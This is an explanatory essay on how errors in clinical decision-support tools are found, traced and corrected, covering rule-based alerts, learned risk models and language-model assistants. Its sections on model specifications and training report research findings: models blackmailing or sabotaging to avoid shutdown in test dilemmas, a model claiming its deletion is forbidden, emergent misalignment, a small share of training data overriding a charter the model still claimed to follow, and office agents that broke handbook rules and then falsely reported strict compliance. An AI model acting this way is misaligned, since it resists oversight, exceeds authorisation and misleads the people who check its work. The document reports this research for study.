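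Firm rules make an assistant easier to predict and check. Anyone who reads the rule and the answer can usually tell whether the assistant broke the rule, and whether a complaint is about a fault or a policy the complainant dislikes. OpenAI also points out that an assistant sees only the current conversation and rarely knows the user's full situation. If it had to work out the best behaviour from a few general goals, similar requests could get quite different answers.

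A more intelligent model would still need some of these rules, because many of them settle questions of value. More intelligence wouldn't have settled the Plymouth doctors' disagreement about smokers.

Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, publishes a constitution that relies more on explaining values and developing judgment than on rules. The hypothesis behind this approach, as *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes it, is that a model that understands why a rule exists can work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't cover. The opposing hypothesis is that values are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar situations, and that more detailed rules would leave fewer gaps.

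Suppose an assistant has a rule against recommending more than the usual maximum dose of an opioid. A dying patient who has taken opioids for years may need more. An assistant that interprets the rule as protection against accidental overdose could recognise the exception and help the doctor. But the same flexibility could lead it to excuse a dose the rule should have prevented, and a reviewer would find the error harder to prove.

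The two documents differ less than this contrast suggests. OpenAI's document also explains background values, and the company doesn't expect explicit rules to ever capture everything that matters. Claude's constitution contains firm rules too. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026), which presents a method for testing models against any written policy, reports rules in both documents worded with "must", "shall" or "may not".

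### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, an assistant with access to company email learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to train this behaviour out of its models. The researchers tested versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on three such dilemmas, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

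The researchers first trained the model on situations very like the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, and they kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant hadn't taken the unethical option. Training on these examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct only to 15%.

Next, they gave the model temporary instructions while it wrote the example responses, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons. Training on the best set of these examples reduced misconduct to about 3%.

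The third approach instead used conversations in which the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Three million tokens of these conversations (a token is a word or part of a word) matched the result from a set of direct examples 28 times as large.

| Training examples | Approximate size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
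| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a process to see how much it matters. To make the advice conversations, Claude drafted a user's question, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. When the researchers skipped the revision of the question, misconduct rose only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it rose to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

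The advice format did little by itself, and most of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers. The written principles were useful here because they improved the examples. This doesn't prove that reasons alone caused the improvement, since a rewrite can improve an answer in several ways at once. The temporary instructions in the earlier experiment also included directions to follow rules and leave final decisions to humans, which may have helped directly.

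According to the study, a model's test score can be misleading when the test resembles its training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than later models. The score could similarly mislead a hospital that trains an assistant on its standard test cases.

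Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Companies often rename an assistant, so they should probably test it under the new name.

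### Cheese and the reasons for liking it

In Li and colleagues' method, model spec midtraining, developers train a model on many artificial memos, reports and articles that discuss its specification. They do this after general training on text and before training it on demonstrations.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One said that the assistant valued affordable things, and the other said that it valued American things. They trained two copies of a small model, each on documents about one specification, then trained both on the same conversations about cheese.

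The copies learned different values from the same conversations. The first preferred affordable options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The Plymouth doctors' decisions about smokers could also have reflected more than one motive, but with the language model, a written explanation determined which motive it learned.

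The researchers then tried the method on misconduct. They wrote a specification explaining, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The demonstrations were short, simple conversations. In the tests, an assistant managing company email learned that it might be replaced and had a chance to do harm, such as leaking company data.

Li and colleagues compared their method with a version of deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024. The technique trains a model on examples that include reasoning about the specification before the answer. They reproduced only the stage that uses demonstrations, so their comparison doesn't cover the whole technique.

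| Model | Misconduct at the start | After demonstrations with reasoning | After specification documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. But when the researchers increased the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, Qwen3-32B did about as well with reasoned demonstrations alone as with the documents added. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so the test was too easy to show a difference between them. A builder with few good examples has more to gain from explaining the principles than one with a great many well-reasoned ones.

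### Bare rules, more rules or reasons

Li and colleagues also directly compared firm rules with explained judgment. They wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules. The second and third were the same length, so neither had the advantage of more text.

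Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. The explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model misuses a safety rule to justify harm. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* gives an example in which a model generated an argument that its own deletion was the kind of irreversible action a rule was supposed to prevent.

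With bare rules, this kind of misuse appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%. Concrete guidance also worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human, so guidance still needs to specify what its values require. The results support giving reasons with rules. The engineers who revised MYCIN's rules had needed those reasons too.

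These results are limited evidence for decision support. Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship programme and share several authors. They measured misconduct in simulated dilemmas, not whether an assistant gives correct advice, such as recommending the right antibiotic. Li and colleagues' specification addressed self-preservation, the same motive that their tests provoked. They didn't test whether the effect would survive reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful results.

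### A few contrary examples

Other researchers have found the effect of such documents easier to undo. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes models that assign crews to trading ships in an invented world. A charter requires them to share the work fairly, without considering price, while a rival policy requires them to choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then showed it 8,192 assignments in which both policies gave the same answer. When the policies later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

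They then replaced 164 of those assignments, or 2%, with ones that gave the work to the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It could still recite the charter and claimed to prefer following it, so questioning the model wouldn't have revealed the change in its behavior.

This is less surprising given that the other 98% of assignments fitted both policies, so only the 164 replacements showed which one to follow. A hospital's records may be similar. On most days the guideline and the quickest option agree, and on the few days when they differ, busy staff may well take the quickest option. An assistant fine-tuned on those records could learn the shortcut and still describe the guideline accurately.

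Baines and colleagues also trained models on documents about all seven of the charter's clauses, but demonstrated only five of them. The models learned those five very well. On the other two, the documents raised one model's success from 19% to 53% and another's from 26% to 37%. The improvement was smaller when the documents described these clauses without examples of their use. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to cover rare cases by description alone, but the researchers used an artificial task and ran most versions only once. They also expect that leading developers have better methods.

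The developers' own findings are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on stories about well-behaved AIs mostly disappeared after training in reasoning. In realistic tests, the resulting model behaved no better overall than one trained on stories about badly behaved AIs. That experiment used stories about AI rather than explanations of a specification, and it left out the usual safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning on tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* combined documents with demonstrations and found the demonstrations effective at giving a Gemini model the intended traits, including in unfamiliar situations.

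### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour unintentionally. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

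Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with incorrect advice in many fields, and even with examples that look harmless individually. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training examples known to cause the effect. For 12 of these sets, they also trained models on the same questions with good answers. Those models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the content of the answers caused the effect, not fine-tuning in general.

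Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. It identified a pattern in a model's internal activity and removed it throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the same pattern to an untouched model made it misbehave. Other explanations emphasise the intentions the examples imply, or the training process itself.

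Estimates of how often it happens vary too. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping training early mostly avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the task performance. Domingues and colleagues describe the effect as occurring in many model families and sizes. Part of the disagreement probably comes from measurement, since many studies ask fewer than fifty questions and the results depend on which model grades the answers.

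Domingues and colleagues also found that two models could misbehave at similar overall rates but in very different ways. One might give dangerous advice while the other deceives people, a difference that would matter to a hospital choosing between them. The researchers note that the available remedies reduce the problem without eliminating it, and that some only hide it, so that a model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training.

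The broad effect can also be useful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good behaviour in realistic situations and found improvements well beyond the subjects covered in training.

Most of these experiments used only bad examples, so they don't show that a few mistakes in ordinary medical records would make an assistant malicious. But after fine-tuning an assistant on triage decisions, a hospital should also check how it handles medication questions and requests it ought to refuse, because testing triage alone would miss the kind of change these experiments produced.

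### Obedience to published rules

Developers' specifications are public, so outsiders can test whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models with 2,360 test prompts and found significant gaps between what developers promised and what their models did.

More recently, Rhodes and Singer tested eight models. For each rule, they wrote a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model into breaking the rule. A Claude model judged the answers. GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec at least once, and 36.2% of its answers broke a hard rule. Two Claude models broke the hard rules in their own constitution in 0% and 3.4% of their answers.

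That isn't a fair comparison of the two companies' approaches. GPT-4o dates from 2024, before the version of the Model Spec used in the test. The same two Claude models broke the Model Spec's hard rules in about 19% of answers when tested on them. Models from unrelated companies also scored better on the constitution than on the Model Spec. OpenAI's document seems harder to follow, perhaps because its requirements are more specific.

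On a smaller set of the Model Spec tests, the violation rate was 41.5% for GPT-4o, 31.7% for the newer GPT-5.5, and 22% to 23% for the Claude models. So newer training reduced the gap with the Claude models but didn't eliminate it.

The figures also depend on the judge. On a sample of the answers, GPT-4o's violation rate on its own specification was 35.0% with the Claude judge, 22.5% with a Google model and 42.5% with an OpenAI model. The judges ranked the models similarly for the most part, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Rhodes and Singer also found that their method sometimes dropped a rule's exceptions, which overstates how often the models break the rules.

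Their attempt to use professional rules in the same way ran into a different problem. About 68% of the rules they found in the developers' specifications were ones that an assistant could obey or break in a single response. The figure for financial conduct regulations was only 25%, because most regulations tell a firm what to do. Before a bank can expect an assistant to comply with the regulations, someone has to work out what they require of the assistant, which is much the same job that MYCIN's engineers did with medical textbooks.

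*TenetBench (2026)* tests professional ethics more directly, with 3,433 requests that conflict with Russian professional codes, each paired with a harmless version. It evaluated 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode, and most treated requests to break a code as ordinary work. A model's family and generation affected the results more than its size did.

### Following a company handbook

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Surge AI, is the closest test to everyday professional use. It has 65 tasks in insurance, medical billing, human resources, finance and logistics. Each gives an AI agent a simulated office with files and email, a routine request and a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote the original handbooks, and the researchers changed important rules for each task so that a model couldn't rely on memory.

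Ordinary code checks the results, so the score doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. An agent passes only if it does everything the handbook requires and nothing it forbids. In July 2026, the best agent passed 36.2% of its attempts, and most of the leading models passed less than 25%. Scores have risen since then, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which also lists current results for the handbook test, shows Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 52.3%.

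Under the strict scoring, an attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, so these scores are lower than the agents' success rates on individual requirements. Each task has about 13 requirements. An agent that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of its attempts (0.92¹³ ≈ 0.34). Allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the leading scores, but the missed requirement was often an important safeguard, such as an approval or an instruction to stop.

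In one human-resources task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who wasn't one of them sent an email ordering an employee's immediate removal. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for the required authorisation, found none and went ahead anyway.

In a finance task, an analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, then mistook the analyst for the finance controller and accepted it. Extra reasoning didn't prevent the error, because it led the model to dismiss a correct suspicion.

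A medical-billing task required a laboratory result less than six months old. The patient's result was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. In nearly all the failed attempts, the agent ended with a similar assurance, often citing the section it had broken.

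If such an agent only made recommendations, a person could stop a wrongful dismissal, but the advice they read would include a confident claim of compliance. Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules outside the model, with ordinary software that checks each action. A program could block any dismissal ticket that lacked written authorisation from one of the two named people, however persuasive the vice-president's email was. The assistant could still read the emails and prepare the paperwork, but enforcement of the rule would no longer depend on it.

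## Finding, tracing and correcting errors

Ordinary software can block an assistant's worst actions, but any decision-support tool will still give some wrong advice. Someone has to notice the error, and the tool's owners then have to trace it to a cause, correct the cause and check that the correction hasn't broken anything else. How they do this depends on the kind of tool.

| Step | Rule-based tool | Learned model | Language-model assistant |
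|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Users report wrong alerts but seldom missing ones | Accuracy falls, often visibly only once outcomes are known | Someone checks a plausible answer against the facts |
| Trace | Find the rule that fired and the data it used | Read the model's terms, or vary the inputs and watch the output | Read everything the model received, then vary it and rerun |
| Correct | Edit the rule or its list of codes | Edit a term, or change the data and retrain | Edit the instructions |
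| Check | Rerun old cases through all the rules | Compare old and new versions on fixed and recent cases | Rerun old cases several times each |

Written rules are the easiest to trace and edit, but this helps only after someone notices an error. Hospitals have used faulty rules for years without noticing.

### A reminder that stopped working

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traces the rule's failure to November 2009, when the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the rule, so it kept checking for code 40.

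At first this made no difference, because patients already taking the drug kept the old code and new patients weren't due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013, Adam Wright happened to choose this rule for a demonstration, and it failed for several test patients. The team fixed it the next day.

The researchers then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired each day. One graph showed that a rule recommending a blood lead test for two-year-olds had stopped firing in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching rules for children aged one, three and four had worked throughout. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, on gender and smoking status, without saying which values should count. The program treated a condition with no values as false, so the rule could never fire.

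Finding out what had happened took much longer than fixing it would have. Staff were supposed to record every edit in a separate database, but it showed no change to this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to work out the order or dates of the edits. The team finally had backup tapes from a month before the fault and a month after it restored, and compared the two versions of the rule. They never learned why anyone had added the conditions. Their best guess is that an engineer meant to edit a different rule.

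If so, the engineer would have tested the other rule and found that it worked. A regression test would have caught the mistake, because it reruns old cases after a change, including cases the change shouldn't affect, to check that the tool still handles them correctly. MYCIN had a library of test cases that ran overnight for this purpose decades earlier, but the Boston hospital had nothing like it for its rules.

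### Faults that users report

The hospital's other two faults produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed drug code | Over 3 years | 9,774 missing alerts | By chance, in a demonstration |
| Empty conditions in the lead rule | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Graphs of past alerts |
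| Software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Complaints from users |
| Failure of an outside drug list | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Complaints from users |

The researchers made these estimates by comparing the actual number of alerts with the number they expected based on the periods before and after each fault. One patient can set off the same alert many times, so the faults affected far fewer patients than alerts.

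The upgrade included a small cleanup of the code that handled reminders. Programmers expected the reminders to stay the same, but afterwards the record of a healthy two-month-old boy contained suggestions for mammograms and cholesterol tests.

The last fault arose in a separate service that the hospital relied on to identify antiplatelets, drugs such as aspirin that help prevent blood clots. After a server restart, the service listed no drugs as antiplatelets. A rule then recommended antiplatelet treatment for heart patients who were already taking it. Reading the rule would have revealed nothing wrong, so tracing the error meant checking the information the rule had received.

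Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at American hospitals and clinics. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction. Users had alerted 24 of them to malfunctions, while only nine had found any through routine testing. The sample was small and drawn from a mailing list, so the exact proportions mean little. But a hospital that relies on complaints will hear mostly about alerts that appear when they shouldn't, because doctors rarely notice when a reminder fails to appear.

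*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) analysed 68 faults from 14 American sites. The most common causes were mistakes in building a rule, such as typing the wrong age limit, and mistakes in designing one, such as forgetting an exception. New codes were the next most common cause. For example, one medical centre had a rule that reminded doctors to check blood levels of the drug carbamazepine. When a new brand, Equetro, came out, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the rule, so doctors whose patients took Equetro got no reminders. Other rules passed their tests and then failed when staff moved them to the live system.

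*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving the way a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes by which the drug doesn't reach the whole body. As a result, a warning meant for tablets might appear for a skin cream.

Graphs of how often each alert fires would have revealed most of the Boston faults early. But they compare a rule with its own past, so they can't expose a rule that was wrong from the start. Finding those rules takes test cases with known answers. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* (2020) reports that a kidney-transplant tool, when first tested on invented and real patients, caught 76% of the interactions between drugs and laboratory results that it should have caught. The researchers fixed bugs and retested until it caught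 all of them. Because they kept going until those cases passed, the final 100% is weak evidence of how the tool would perform on new patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A learned model also depends on codes and outside services, so it can fail in all these ways. It can also learn a pattern that is true of the records but dangerous in use. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, which comes from a project in the mid-1990s.

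The project's researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

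Their reason came from a different program, which learned readable rules from the same kind of data. One of its rules was that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This pattern did appear in the records, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A tool that used this pattern to choose whom to admit would have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that explained their lower death rate.

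The networks had almost certainly learned the same thing. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received unusually intensive care, a network might rate pregnancy as protective without anyone knowing. The researchers chose logistic regression because they could see its weight for asthma and change it.

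Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a model designed to be both accurate and readable:

score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for a few pairs of facts

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The curve for age, for example, is flat up to 50 and climbs steeply between 66 and 90. The program learns the curves from the data, adds up their values for a patient to get a score, and converts the score to a probability of death, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

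On patients outside its training data, this model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a less readable method that combines many decision trees. So on this problem, the readable model was no less accurate than those two methods.

The new model also treated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients had also received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s project had missed both of these patterns. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the speaker said the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too. Nobody had known, because the rule-learning program happened not to produce a rule about it, so the researchers had been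 right to be cautious.

### Editing what a model learned

An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. In an invented example, a patient's other facts add up to a score of −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Asthma contributes −0.3, which lowers the total to −2.5 and the risk to 7.6%. If the expert changes the term to +0.3, the total becomes −1.9 and the risk 13%. The other curves stay the same.

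The expert has to choose the +0.3 from medical knowledge, much as MYCIN's experts chose their certainty factors, because the records contain little about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. The edit adds explicit guidance to the learned model, and someone should write down who chose the number and why.

An ordinary accuracy test may also give the repaired model a lower score. The asthma patients in the test data received intensive care too, so the unrepaired model predicts their deaths better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the test rewards a model for learning these patterns. He adds that the unrepaired model suits health insurers, who presumably want to predict what will happen under the usual care. But it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A hospital that automatically keeps the highest-scoring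 version could discard the repaired one.

The pattern is hard to see in a neural network because no single number represents the effect of asthma. Many internal units combine asthma with everything else about the patient, and the effect of each unit depends on the others. Researchers who already suspect asthma can still test the network by switching asthma from "yes" to "no" and comparing the predictions. But they won't find the chest-pain pattern until someone thinks to test chest pain.

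Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not help much either. Caruana and colleagues note that retraining after adding or removing a fact changes the curves for related facts. A model trained without asthma data could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing.

Readability also has limits. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, far too many for a doctor to check one by one. A curve also doesn't show why risk changes. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67, which might reflect retirement, a change of insurance or chance.

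### Watching for drift

A tool that is accurate at first can also become inaccurate as the world changes, which engineers call drift. The patients may change, for instance when a new clinic sends older people to the hospital. Or the same signs may start to predict a different outcome, as when a better treatment makes an illness less deadly. A hospital can detect the first kind of drift as soon as the patients arrive, but has to wait for outcomes to detect the second.

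*High Time for Pathology AI*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs lost accuracy over time. The review warns against reading this as the share of medical tools that will get worse, because the study covered many fields.

*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (2026) describes a study by Subasri and colleagues of 143,049 inpatients in Toronto. Changes in patients, admissions and laboratory tests across seven hospitals reduced a model's accuracy. During the Covid-19 pandemic, retraining the model whenever monitoring detected drift raised its AUC by 0.44. If that is a simple difference, the AUC without retraining was at most 0.56, little better than guessing, because an AUC can't exceed 1.

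*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that monitors for drift and decides how to handle updates. For each of 34 measurements, it compares recent patients with earlier ones by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 40% of earlier patients had a temperature below 37°C and only 25% of recent ones do, the gap at that point is 15 percentage points. The software then tests whether each gap is larger than chance would explain, using a strict threshold because running 34 tests makes false alarms more likely. Its drift score appears to be the share of measurements flagged by this test.

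The researchers tested this on real patients from two hospitals. They set the warning level at 0.30 and drew 100 batches of each size from each hospital. With 200 patients per batch, the software flagged only 11% of the batches from the second hospital. With 500, it flagged all of them, and it never raised a false alarm for the first hospital. A small hospital might wait months for 500 suitable patients. The score also detects only the first kind of drift, so it would stay at zero if the same kinds of patients began to respond differently to treatment.

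### When retraining breaks something else

Retraining a model on recent cases, the obvious response to drift, can change all the model's weights at once to suit the new mix of data. Patients who make up a smaller share of that mix may then get worse predictions than before.

Afdideh and colleagues saw something similar with a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, some taken before surgery and some after treatment. They retrained it repeatedly as new scans arrived, and tested each version on the newest batch and on a fixed set of scans that they never used for training. The scores measure how much the model's outline overlaps the reference outline, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

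| Version | Score on newest scans | Score on fixed test set | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.892 | 0.742 | Approve |
| 8 | 0.910 | 0.723 | Reject |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.714 | Reject, with alarm |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.706 | Reject |
| 11 | 0.931 | 0.707 | Reject |

Anyone who looked only at the newest scans would have preferred version 11. The fixed set showed that it had become worse at cases version 7 could handle. (The newest batch was different each time, so some of the apparent improvement may come from easier scans.)

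The rejections depended on a strict rule that a new version must score at least as well on the fixed set as the last approved one. The researchers found that if the rule had tolerated a drop of slightly more than 0.019, it would have approved version 8 and every later version. Each approval would have lowered the standard for the next, and by version 12 the score would have fallen to 0.698. A hospital that compares each version only with the last approved one can accept a large decline in small steps, so it should also set a fixed minimum score.

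AEGIS can also approve a model on condition of closer monitoring, or send it to clinicians for review. In a second experiment, on predicting sepsis, it approved six versions trained on one hospital's patients. Data from another hospital then triggered conditional approval. The next version caught 70.2% of sepsis cases, down from 72.3% for the original model, and AEGIS sent it for review. When the researchers fed in badly corrupted data, the figure fell to 42.8% and AEGIS rejected the model.

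AEGIS also raised an alarm about the version already in use, which did badly on the same data. It assesses that version separately from the update, which is sensible because rejecting a bad update does not make the current version safe. A hospital in this position has no learned model it can trust and needs a fallback, such as a written score.

Afdideh and colleagues designed the later sepsis scenarios to trigger particular decisions, so those results mainly show that the software follows its own logic. They have not tested it in a working hospital. The sepsis model also used information from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, including its length, which nobody yet knows at the time a warning would be useful.

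Retraining isn't always the right repair, and *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a shift first. If a laboratory starts reporting a result in different units, for example, the hospital should convert the units, because retraining on a mixture of old and new units would hide the mistake in the model's weights.

### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical AI usually freeze a model once a regulator has authorised it, partly because a significant change may need a new application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now lets them get approval for some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assess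 their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application, and the maker can then introduce the changes in the plan without applying again.

The plan for a triage tool might have the maker retrain it every six months on data from new patients at the same kinds of hospital, and release the new version only if it misses no more emergencies than the old one in any age group. That plan presumably wouldn't cover extending the tool to children. The FDA's guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

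The main benefit for accountability is that the maker has to choose its tests before it knows the results. If version 11 fails on the fixed set, the maker can't then decide that only the newest scans matter.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA's December 2024 edition allows makers to use another approach if it meets the legal requirements. Afdideh and colleagues argue that regulators leave the hard details open, such as how large a drop in accuracy should block an update. They propose AEGIS to fill that gap, though the thresholds in their experiments are only illustrative. They also point out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a model's gradual decline, because no one is required to report it. A hospital therefore can't assume that the regulator will notice a decline first.

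### Editing an assistant's instructions

Suppose a language-model assistant has the instruction from the earlier example, that patients over 70 with chest pain should be at least triage level 2, but it suggests level 3 for a 74-year-old whose notes mention "tightness" in the chest.

The reviewer should start with everything the model received, including the instructions, the patient's notes and any documents the software added. Experimenting with this input is more informative than asking the assistant for its reasons, since agents that had broken a rule in the handbook tests often cited that rule as proof of compliance. If the reviewer replaces "tightness" with "pain" and the answer changes to level 2, the wording is probably the problem. This gives the hospital something to fix, although it doesn't reveal how the model reached its answer.

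The hospital might then change the instruction to "chest pain, pressure or tightness". Next it should rerun its saved cases, including ones that the edit shouldn't affect, such as a 30-year-old with asthma and a tight chest. If the assistant moves that patient to level 2 as well, the new wording is too broad.

Testing an edit can take far longer than making it. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one run of each case isn't enough. If the model makes a certain mistake 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that it won't appear in ten runs. It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

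The advice can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the hospital has edited nothing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering and too ready to agree with users. In a clinical assistant, the same change would make the model more likely to confirm a doctor's mistaken first guess. A model that is better overall can still make new errors. In the tests described earlier, GPT-5.5 broke the rules in OpenAI's specification less often than GPT-4o did, but that average doesn't show which answers got worse.

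Drift monitoring of the kind AEGIS uses wouldn't catch a change in the model itself, because the patients are the same as before. The hospital needs to know which version it is using and should rerun its saved cases before it moves to a new one. It can do this if it runs the model itself or has a contract that fixes the version. Otherwise, it can rerun a small set of cases every day and look for changes in the output.

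### Records that let someone reconstruct an error

The Boston team needed backup tapes to learn what one rule had said more than three years earlier. Whatever the law requires, a hospital that wants to investigate a wrong recommendation should have these records for it:

- The inputs as the tool received them, with times. Staff may later correct a laboratory result, and the current record would then make the tool's advice look stranger than it was.
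- The exact version of the tool, including its code lists and any outside services it used.
- The text of the rule that fired, or the full instructions and documents that a language model received.
- The output as the person saw it. For a language model, rerunning the request may produce a different answer, and the provider may have retired the version.
- What the person did next, and their reason if they gave one.

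The kidney-transplant tool kept part of this record automatically by logging each time a rule fired and how the doctor responded. But a log of alerts doesn't include those that should have appeared and didn't, so to find a fault like the one in the amiodarone rule, the hospital also has to record when the tool checked a patient and recommended nothing.

Changes to the tool need their own record. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) recommends a file that gives the reason for each change, the parts of the system it affected and the evidence that it worked. For a learned model, the file should also identify the training data. Afdideh and colleagues' software, for example, gives every batch of data a version and records its source and who labelled it. Without these details, nobody can tell which data introduced a fault or return to the data used before it.

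Logs, like alerts, can fail without anyone noticing. The Boston hospital had two records of changes to its rules, one manual and one automatic, and neither was good enough when someone needed it. A hospital can test its own logs by picking a recommendation from last year and asking someone who wasn't involved to work out exactly why the tool made it.

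## Helping people notice when the tool is wrong

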